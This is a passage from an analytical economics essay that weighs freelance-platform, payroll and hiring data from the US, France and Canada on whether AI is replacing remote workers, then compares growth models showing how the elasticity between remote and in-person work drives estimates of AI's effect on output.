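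Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. They agreed in December 2025 to offer AI training to freelancers, and Upwork became available inside ChatGPT in April 2026 (Yeung, 2026, *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*). Upwork promotes its monthly hiring report as "an early signal of broader shifts" and publishes it just before the official US employment figures. It benefits if investors believe that its data predict the wider economy and that AI will bring it more business than it takes away.

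### Do the gains offset the losses?

Upwork's figures for the second quarter of 2026 allow a rough test. AI-related work had grown by 22 percent in a year, to an annual rate of about $330 million, or $83 million a quarter. Working backward from the growth rates gives the figures for the previous year.

| Spending through Upwork, $ millions | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
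| AI-related work | 68 | 83 | +15 |
| All other work | 934 | 883 | −51 |
| Total | 1,002 | 966 | −36 |

AI-related work grew by $15 million while all other work shrank by $51 million, so the growth offset about 30 percent of the decline, but AI did not cause all of that decline. The 10 percent of spending that Upwork considers exposed was worth about $100 million a quarter. If AI reduced that spending by 15 percent, the loss would cancel out the $15 million gain, and a larger reduction would make AI a net loss for freelancers on Upwork. Brown's statement that exposed work was shrinking faster than expected makes a net loss likely, but Upwork would have to publish the size of the fall to settle the question.

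The larger budgets for AI-related projects change this only slightly. About 16 percent of Upwork's postings mention AI. If all of these were new and had budgets 52 percent above the rest, they would raise the average budget by about 8 percent, enough to offset a fall of just under 8 percent in the number of postings. Postings fell by more than twice that in the first half of 2026.

Total spending fell again in the third quarter, to $914 million, according to the company's remarks to investors. Upwork (2026) also reported that spending on "AI-skilled talent" had grown by 55 percent to $112 million. Growth in AI-related work had slowed from 50 percent at the end of 2025 to 22 percent in the second quarter, but the new figure may not be comparable, because people with AI skills can also do ordinary projects. If it includes those projects, it will rise as more freelancers list AI among their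 skills, even if what clients want doesn't change. On the rival platform Fiverr, 76 percent of freelancers already use AI tools, according to Huxiu.

The gains do not necessarily go to the people who have lost work. Entry-level projects fell from nearly 15 percent of Upwork's total in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025, and almost half of the new AI projects in IT require an expert. Competition is also reducing pay per contract for some AI work. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork had 90 percent more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but the average contract paid 13 percent less. Total pay for this work still rose by about 65 percent.

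### From chatbots to agents

Most of this evidence concerns clients and freelancers who use chatbots. The early studies ended before agents were useful, and the exposure score Siddiq and Zhang used does not account for agents. Demand for exposed work had already fallen by February 2026, when the best agents could complete only 4 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients could use ChatGPT to write a product description they considered good enough, without waiting for an agent that could finish a professional's project.

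Freelancers also use AI in ways that the platform's data doesn't show. In an Upwork survey, nearly half of freelancers said their latest project had involved AI, about three times the share of postings that mention it. If a freelancer has an agent do half the work and charges the same price, AI has replaced hours of human labor, but the contract looks the same. The change would become visible only when competition forced the price down.

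In August 2026 Upwork opened a service through which AI agents can draft job postings and search for freelancers, and spending on work that started this way grew by more than 150 percent from September to October. Such contracts can appear even when AI has replaced most of the paid work. Suppose a client would once have paid a developer $2,000 for an online store, but now an agent builds the store and hires someone for $200 to repair the checkout page. The number of contracts stays the same while spending on freelancers falls by $1,800, so spending is the better measure of substitution by agents.

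Even total spending on Upwork, about $3.7 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, is a tiny part of remote work. Erdil's estimate for all jobs that people can do from home was about $20 trillion, roughly 5,500 times as much. Freelance projects are also easier to hand to AI than most employees' work, so freelance demand could fall years before office employment falls by a similar amount, or the decline could remain confined to freelancing.

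Larger contracts would provide a better test of whether agents are replacing freelancers, because the work that clients have taken back so far is mostly cheap and quick. An agent that could manage a whole project should also reduce demand for contracts worth thousands of dollars, including in fields such as video and 3D design, where chatbots are of limited use. In the third quarter of 2026, contracts of $100,000 or more on Upwork were still up 7 percent from a year earlier. If Upwork regularly published spending by contract size and type of work, researchers could see a decline in large contracts well before it affected the company's total.

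## Looking for substitution in payrolls, hiring and business use

Employment of young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of their peers in other jobs, while overall employment has kept growing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the gap at 19 percent in June 2026. French hiring records show a similar pattern, but Canadian statistics mostly do not. Salaried jobs make up far more of remote work than freelancing does, so an indicator of substitution depends heavily on how analysts interpret these records.

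### The 19 percent gap

The US data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using the 2023 β score, and compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

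From November 2022 to June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed groups therefore ended 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 89/110). Almost half of this gap is missing growth, and the rest is lost jobs. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

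The researchers also found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Both findings can be true because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in exposed jobs in 2022. The missing jobs therefore amount to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 1.2 percent of all employment in the sample.

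AI can substitute for workers even when there is "no widespread displacement", since a firm can give new work to AI instead of hiring a graduate. The ADP records fit this pattern, because the gap opened mainly through reduced hiring. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged, though it excludes bonuses and equity.

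How people use AI in an occupation also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Each additional standard deviation of automation was associated with 9.8 points less employment growth for the youngest workers, and the association weakened with age. They found no such association for working alongside the AI. Yin and Ogut had found that switching from consumer to business conversations could reverse this kind of result, but the estimate here was still 8.4 points with later data that included business use.

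### Why France and Canada look different

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The 20.8-point gap narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). It amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the exposed occupations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

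The French gap of 20.8 points represents a much smaller loss of jobs than the 21-point gap in the ADP data, because the French figure counts people starting jobs and the American one counts people who have them. Departures from permanent jobs also fell in France, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. A hypothetical employer with 1,000 young permanent staff, which used to hire 200 and lose 200 a year, shows how these changes combine.

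| | Hires | Departures | Change in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Most exposed jobs | 143 | 154 | −11 |
| Least exposed jobs | 185 | 188 | −3 |

After a year, the staff in exposed jobs has shrunk by about 1 percent, even though hiring has fallen by more than a quarter. This small decline helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Most of the missing hires in the example also appear not to be substitution, because the employer makes 57 fewer hires but has 46 fewer departures to replace. Workers may be staying because other employers have stopped hiring, perhaps partly because of AI, so fewer departures can be a result of lower hiring as well as a cause.

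Counting only permanent contracts could exaggerate the French decline further. An employer unsure how much work AI will soon do might offer a graduate a temporary contract instead, which would lower permanent hiring without lowering employment. In the ADP data, including part-time and temporary workers made little difference.

In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026), Mehdi and Frenette found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is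 to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

Growth in total employment would not contradict the American result, since the most exposed occupations grew in the ADP sample too. The Canadian figures for young people in Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* are a better test, but they cover ages 15 to 29 over a whole decade, so a recent fall among new graduates could easily be missed. Canadian businesses have also been hiring less in jobs with low exposure, which is stronger evidence against AI as the cause. However, the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, while the rates at which workers leave or lose jobs have stayed about equal. That change dates from 2019, so some of it may have come before ChatGPT.

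The American gap is also much smaller in a national survey. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and highly exposed occupations, and the Census Bureau revised its survey weights, which complicates comparisons over time.

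The gap in professional, information and financial services was similar in the two sources, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. It is therefore risky to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole economy, but the results support a real gap in office industries, the first place to look for remote-work substitution.

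### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work itself

Jobs that people can do remotely differ from other jobs in several ways that affected hiring after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these differences by adding information about each occupation to their estimates. The table gives the gap in employment growth, with 95 percent margins of error, between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms that ADP had served since 2018.

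| What the estimate accounts for | Gap in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | ±7.8 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | 15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | ±10.4 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote job ads | 8.0 | ±11.2 |

According to Fortune (2026), Google economists attributed the gap to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Accounting for rates barely changes the estimate, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries such as construction, so it could miss an effect on software companies. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and started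 to fall.

Pandemic over-hiring is most plausible in technology. Insee's *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026) found IT employment falling in both France and the United States, which could mean that AI is replacing programmers or that companies had hired too many. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap when they excluded technology firms and, separately, computer occupations.

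They also checked whether employment in exposed jobs was just returning to normal. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in those jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, then it fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had brought exposed jobs roughly back to their earlier position by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterward. A return to normal should have stopped at that point, though a slower decline that began before the pandemic could have continued.

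Dobson (2026) reports in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* that remote work may itself reduce hiring of young people. Lambert and Schindler used job ads and online professional profiles and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect that the different data explain the disagreement, so neither result is conclusive.

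Offshoring is harder to rule out. If employers had moved junior work abroad, jobs that require someone on site should have been unaffected, yet the gap also appears in occupations that Dingel and Neiman classed as impossible to do from home. But those occupations include bookkeeping clerks, whose work clients routinely buy from freelancers online, so the test rules out offshoring more convincingly for receptionists and bank tellers than for bookkeepers. Hiring data from the countries that receive offshored work would help separate the two explanations, because offshoring would raise employment there, while AI that replaced American bookkeepers would probably replace Indian ones too.

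Controlling for the share of workers with degrees weakens the case that AI is responsible more than any other control. It halves the gap, and with all the controls together the gap could be zero. Covid disrupted the schooling of recent graduates, which might have made employers less willing to hire them. But AI is good at the written, standardized knowledge that universities teach, so this control may remove part of AI's own effect. These possibilities are hard to separate with this data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed grew, so a decline in graduates' skills can't be the whole explanation.

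Bergeaud and colleagues could check these rival explanations in a different way, by linking French employment records to a survey of firms' AI use, though their headline figures are simple changes in hiring. ADP's firm records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only group workers by state. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and by less in the states that use it least. That is consistent with an effect of AI, but states also differ in other ways, such as the size of their technology industries.

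### Firms that use AI and firms with remote staff

Business use of AI is now common enough for substitution to be possible in many firms. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, rising to more than 80 percent of firms with 500 or more. Firms used it mainly in support functions. Only 31 percent of the users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains. A firm that has not yet saved any time has little reason to cut staff because of AI, although it may hold back on hiring in the hope of future savings.

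Firms' expectations about jobs are mixed. The French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years. In a wider euro-area survey described by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may have more money to spend on AI. In Canada, almost 90 percent of the firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49.

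Firms with more remote staff appear to adopt AI faster. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025) measures adoption by mentions of generative AI in nearly all US online job ads up to September 2024. Technology firms favor both remote work and AI, which could skew a simple comparison, so Schubert looked at remote work that firms offered because of outside pressure, such as long local commutes or competitors that let people work from home. A remote share 10 percentage points higher raised the share of hiring that called for generative AI skills by at least 0.6 points. Schubert's explanation is that going remote makes firms invest in digital systems and technical skills, which make AI easier to introduce.

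After ChatGPT's release, the tenth of firms most exposed to AI cut their remote hiring by about 19 percent relative to a weighted mix of similar firms. They advertised fewer jobs of every kind, but remote job ads fell most. This could be substitution, but in Schubert's model, AI takes over routine tasks and leaves people with decisions that need more guidance, so managers want them back in the office. A firm can then advertise fewer remote jobs and still employ people to do the same work on site. An indicator should therefore count everyone whose work could be done remotely, whether or not the job ad offers remote work.

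### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts by the reason employers give. In the first half of 2026, it counted more than 100,000 cuts that companies attributed to AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). That is about 0.07 percent of the 148 million US jobs in OpenAI's framework.

This count can be too high because employers choose the explanation. The French treasury (DG Trésor) notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons. The count can also be too low, since some companies cut jobs because of AI without saying so publicly. More seriously, it covers only layoffs, and most of the adjustment seems to be happening in other ways. An Irish government report also found that the adjustment came mainly through hiring and entry, according to Gizmodo.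 The global chairman of the accounting firm PwC, citing AI, said it had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026. That decision involved about as many jobs as six months of AI-attributed cuts, but none of them would appear in a layoff count.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines the cuts with average salaries to estimate lost wages per person in each state. It has the same faults as the layoff data, and it also ignores re-employment. A software engineer on $90,000 who finds an equally well-paid job after three months has lost $22,500, not a year's salary. The dashboard also leaves out productivity gains and the jobs that AI creates. It makes the possible cost to a state easier to picture, but it doesn't measure the wages people have actually lost.

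Layoff announcements, unlike payrolls, include the employer's stated reason, often before the workers leave. Researchers could use them to choose firms to examine, then check whether those firms' output held up and whether they later rehired. Unemployment benefit claims are a more independent source. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study of such claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

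### What replacement by agents would look like

If agents began to replace remote workers at scale, the gap should spread to older workers, because an agent that can finish a whole project can do more than the simple tasks firms give to beginners. Workers aged 26 to 30 are the next group to watch. In the ADP firms followed since 2018, their employment grew 4.8 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the gap was 7.4 points and statistically significant, but it shrank to 1.4 points after accounting for degrees.

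Departures should also start to rise in exposed occupations relative to others. An employer that only stops hiring cannot shrink its staff faster than people leave. The invented French employer, with 200 departures a year among 1,000 staff, could lose at most 20 percent of its staff in a year without layoffs or buyouts. A faster fall would mean that it was removing existing staff. Employment should fall more in jobs that can be done entirely by computer than in exposed jobs that need someone on site, such as bank teller. Firms that use AI heavily should also employ fewer people than similar firms while producing at least as much. The French data have not shown this difference.

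These tests could miss some substitution. A new company that uses agents from the start might take customers from an older one without hiring the staff it would once have needed. ADP's fixed set of firms would include only the older company, whose job losses could look like the result of ordinary competition.

Faster changes can be detected sooner. The estimate for the youngest workers has a margin of about 7 points, so a gap smaller than that could be due to chance. The 19 percent gap has recently been widening by about 4 points a year, and a new gap growing at that pace would take nearly two years to become clear. One growing by 10 points a year would take eight or nine months. Hiring would give an earlier sign. If the employer with 1,000 staff gave half of its usual vacancies to agents, hiring would fall by 50 percent at once, while the number of staff would take a year to fall by 10 percent.

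Publication adds further delay. The ADP results for June 2026 appeared on August 12. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers promise monthly updates on a public dashboard. The French study came out in October with data that ended in March, a delay that Moore and Shiskin would have considered too long for a leading indicator.

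## Working out what substituted tasks would do to growth

Payroll records can show that employers hire fewer people for work AI can do, but not how much more the economy produces. Estimates of the effect on output range from a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over ten years to an economy more than ten times its present size. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how far an abundance of that work can make up for a shortage of other work.

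### The estimate of less than 1 percent

The low estimates use economist Charles Hulten's rule. Under this rule, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by those tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the percentage saved on them. If bookkeeping accounts for 1 percent of costs and software makes it 30 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.3 percent.

Acemoglu (2025) applied the rule to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. The table shows the multiplication with rounded inputs, next to an invented example with higher inputs.

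| Input | Acemoglu | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 35% |
| Part of it that firms will find worth automating within ten years | 23% | 60% |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 50% |
| Labor's share of the cost of these tasks | 54% | 54% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 5.7% |

The 23 percent figure is the most outdated of these inputs. It came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for their own systems. Firms now rent general-purpose models. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That estimate comes from tests in math, science and games of skill, and leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work, so the share of tasks worth automating has probably risen by much less than prices have fallen.

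The 27 percent saving is the average from two early experiments in which people used a chatbot for writing and customer support. Agents that finish a project alone can save more, and the best one now completes 41.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But only 31 percent of the French firms using generative AI in early 2026 had seen any productivity gain. The exposure figure is also uncertain, because average exposure scores differ by a factor of 3.6 depending on which model does the rating.

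Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel redid the calculation with different inputs and put the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Other forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth mostly fall between the two. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists 0.15 points from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 0.2 from the IMF and 0.4 to 1.3 from the OECD.

### A model with two kinds of work

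Hulten's rule works well for small savings. It fails when AI makes a large part of the economy's work nearly free, because people then change what they buy and which jobs they do. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs that can be done from home pay about 46 percent of US wages. If labor income is 60 percent of GDP, those jobs account for about 28 percent of the economy. If all that work became free, the rule would give a gain of 28 percent, whether or not anyone could use a hundred times as much of it.

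For larger changes, economists use a production function, which is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. A simple version has two kinds of work:

Y = [s(AR)^r + (1 − s)P^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, P is the amount of in-person work, s is the weight of remote work, and A is the multiple by which AI expands remote work. The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how readily one input can replace another as it becomes relatively cheaper.

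Suppose that R and P both start at 1, so output does too, and that s is 0.4, which is between remote jobs' share of US employment and their share of US wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and ten times as much remote work raises output to 1/(0.4/10 + 0.6), or about 1.6. With an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to A^0.4.

| Elasticity | Output at A = 10 | Output at A = 100 | Remote work's share of income at A = 100 |
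|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 40% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 21 | 87% |

The elasticity matters far more than whether remote work expands tenfold or a hundredfold. If the elasticity is below 1, in-person work limits how much output can grow. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise to at most 1/0.6, or 1.67, times its original level, and a tenfold expansion of remote work delivers 84 percent of that possible gain. AI could then keep improving on every test of remote work for years while adding little more to output.

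Homebuilding shows how the ceiling arises. A hundred times as many architects' drawings will not produce more houses if the number of builders stays the same. But people who cannot get a bigger house may instead buy something that needs little in-person work, such as software or online lessons. The more willing they are to switch, the higher the elasticity and the less the shortage of builders limits the economy.

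### How Epoch AI gets a doubling or a tenfold rise

In work published by Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used a formula of this kind to estimate how much fully automating remote work would raise US output. He gave remote work a weight of 0.34 and assumed that AI would multiply the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the people it displaced would move to in-person work. He found that GDP would roughly double at an elasticity of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10. If the change took a decade, growth would average over 7 percent a year in the low case and over 25 percent in the high one.

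A substantial part of the growth in the low estimate comes from displaced workers moving into in-person work. At an elasticity of 0.5, abundant remote work alone could multiply output by only 1.5. If the displaced workers are as productive as those already working in person, they expand in-person work by about a quarter, which raises the multiple to 1.9.

Barnett considers the high case more likely, and part of his evidence for a high elasticity comes from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and some of that fall was because millions of people stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to these data gave an elasticity of 12.9, which Barnett tells readers to treat with great caution.

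The pandemic is weak evidence for the elasticity, because most people who went home kept doing the same tasks. Accountants working from home did not replace nurses or truck drivers, who went on working. Barnett acknowledges that GDP may have fallen only slightly because many tasks could already be done remotely. He argues that this would also imply a large effect from automation, since AI would have more work to take over. He is right that there would be more work, but a larger remote share does not remove the ceiling when the elasticity is below 1.

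Barnett also uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers as a stand-in. An analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be closer to 4 because studies with low estimates were more likely to be published. This is better evidence, but the divide between skilled and unskilled work only loosely matches the one between remote and in-person work. Surgeons are skilled and work in person, while many data-entry clerks have no degree and work at a computer. The studies also observed fairly modest changes in the supply of graduates, and nobody knows whether the same elasticity would hold if one kind of work became a hundred times as abundant.

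The low value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods. Barnett chose it as a pessimistic limit because other goods are poor substitutes for food.

### The case for bottlenecks

Many growth economists think the elasticity is well below 1. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that tasks AI cannot do may be bottlenecks, or "weak links", that limit growth even when AI does everything else extremely well. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) relays Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a seal failed.

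Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

New output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − share))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity and the share is the tasks' present share of GDP. The formula is the two-input model with A set to infinity. For software, at about 2 percent of US GDP, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 is only 2 percent. For all the cognitive work a remote worker could do, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output rises by 14 percent at an elasticity of 0.25, by 50 percent at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level at 0.75. At their preferred value of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19 percent, though they report 18.

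Their main argument for an elasticity below 1 is that, at 1 or above, making even a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite, which is absurd. Computers offer a historical test. An ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Suppose computing had started with a weight of 2 percent in the two-input formula. An elasticity of 2 would imply that output had grown about 40,000-fold, which plainly did not happen. An elasticity of 1 would imply a rise of only 45 percent, which is easy to reconcile with half a century of ordinary growth. The history of computing is therefore strong evidence against a high elasticity, but weaker evidence for one as low as 0.3.

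The comparison with computers also understates the effect AI could have. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are themselves remote work, so an AI system that did all remote work would remove many of the bottlenecks that kept computers from having a larger effect. A system that did only half of it might leave most of them in place.

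Barnett measures something partly different from what Jones and Tonetti measure. Jones and Tonetti look at tasks within production, where each step tends to need the others, while Barnett looks at two broad kinds of worker. An economy can shift between kinds of worker by changing what it makes as well as how it makes it. Such shifts take time, so the elasticity is probably lower in the first few years of automation than after a decade or two. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to bottlenecks.

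### Workers who move and machines that accumulate

The formula for infinite productivity holds everything else fixed, but displaced workers can take other jobs. In the example with a remote weight of 0.4 and an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1.67. If 40 percent of workers were remote and half of them moved to in-person jobs, in-person work would grow by a third and the ceiling would rise to 2.2. If all remote workers moved, it would rise to 2.8. These figures assume that a former accountant is immediately as productive as an experienced nurse or electrician, but retraining can take years.

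Firms can also build more machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which people can do every task and machines can do a growing share. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so bottlenecks are strong. Automation lets machines do more tasks, but building enough machines takes years of saving and investment.

Their equations can be used to calculate the effects of suddenly automating remote work. In their model, machines do 61 percent of all tasks at the start. If AI then took over 34 percent of the tasks that people still do, machines would do 74 percent. Before anyone had built more machines, output would rise by 26 percent, but wages would fall by 31 percent because workers would crowd into the remaining tasks. Most of the extra output would come after this fall in wages, once investment had increased the stock of machines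 about two and a half times. Output would then be roughly double its starting level, and wages would be at least 80 percent higher than before the automation.

Korinek and Suh simulated a similar case, in which AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks, such as those in cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year. In their two scenarios where automation becomes complete, after 20 years in one and 5 years in the other, wages collapse without recovering and growth settles at 18 percent a year.

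The 18 percent depends heavily on how much a unit of capital is assumed to produce. Long-run growth in the model equals (A − ρ − δ)/η, where A is now the yearly output of a unit of capital, ρ is people's impatience to consume, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With Korinek and Suh's values, this is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18 percent. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units a year instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 percent.

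Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), adds feedback from growth to AI. Investment buys computing power, which is used to train AI systems that can do more tasks and to run more copies of them. The extra output then pays for more investment. The model allows only elasticities below 1, and its default setting works out to about 0.6. Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth could exceed 20 percent a year by the time AI could do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year required AI to be able to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

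A rough calculation accounts for much of GATE's high growth rates. Suppose that AI does 30 percent of tasks at negligible cost and all the displaced workers move to the other 70 percent. At GATE's default elasticity, the economy's effective labor rises by a factor of 2.5. If labor has a weight of 0.6 in output, output rises by a factor of about 1.7. That is growth of 20 percent a year if it happens over three years, and less than 6 percent a year over ten. GATE's high growth rates therefore reflect the speed of automation as well as its extent.

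Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that investors doubted how far automation could go, that AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, and that no displaced worker found other tasks to do. Growth still reached 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated. This result is the best reply to the view that bottlenecks must keep growth near its usual rate, because the model includes them.

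But GATE's forecasts for the near future were much too high. Its default settings put growth at 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, spending on computing could exceed 10 percent of world GDP. In the first quarter of 2026, US investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4 percent of GDP, double its earlier share but still far below 10 percent. The model also doesn't distinguish office work from physical work. The first 30 percent of tasks it automates could well be remote ones, but the next 30 percent would need robots, and GATE doesn't allow for robotics lagging behind.

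### When AI does the research

Research is the most promising way past the bottlenecks, since scientists who work at a computer are also remote workers. GATE includes AI's effect on chips and algorithms but leaves out its effect on all other research, which makes the model cautious in this respect. Korinek and Suh include it, and find that growth keeps accelerating once

Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

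where Γ is the automated share of research, Φ is the automated share of production, and θ describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones. Jones and Tonetti use −2 for the last of these, which means that ideas get harder to find. With that value, an economy that had automated half of research and 60 percent of production would score 0.42. Automating 80 percent of research and 75 percent of production would give 1.07, just over the threshold.

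Past that threshold, the model's output becomes infinite in finite time, which cannot literally happen. The result also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between production tasks, so it leaves out the strong bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti emphasize. When Korinek and Suh instead modeled an economy without automated research and gave scarce resources such as minerals a weight of 10 percent, output eventually stopped growing.

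Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a middle position by separating two kinds of work. Bottleneck work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without holding back anything else. If AI can eventually do every task and computing power keeps expanding, AI will take over all the bottleneck work. Output then grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does science:

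growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power grew by 20 percent a year and β were 3, the value Jones and Tonetti assume, output would grow by about 27 percent a year. That is close to the 30 percent mark for explosive growth, but growth would not keep accelerating. Wages would stop rising with output, and labor's share of income would approach zero.

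Restrepo's result doesn't apply to an economy that has automated only remote work. The paper's likely bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, and delivering goods. Much of this work is physical, so AI would have to control machines well enough to do it. In the two-input model with an elasticity of 0.5 and abundant remote work, output rises almost exactly in proportion to in-person work, so robots that doubled in-person work would double output. AI researchers might design such robots quickly, but factories would still have to build them, and robots are currently cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

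Research itself may have bottlenecks. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that millions of AI researchers could still make slow progress if nobody found good ways to divide a problem among them and combine their results.

### A larger economy or a faster-growing one

Automating a fixed set of tasks makes the economy larger, but growth stays high only while the change is under way. The next table spreads the gains from the two-input model, with a weight of 0.4 and A = 100, over ten and twenty years. Ordinary growth would add to these gains.

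| Elasticity | Total rise in output | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 21 times | 36% | 16% |

Growth exceeds 30 percent a year only in the fastest case. After the transition, growth depends on what can still expand. In the low-elasticity case, that is in-person work, so without better robots or faster population growth, the economy would return to slow growth at a higher level of income.

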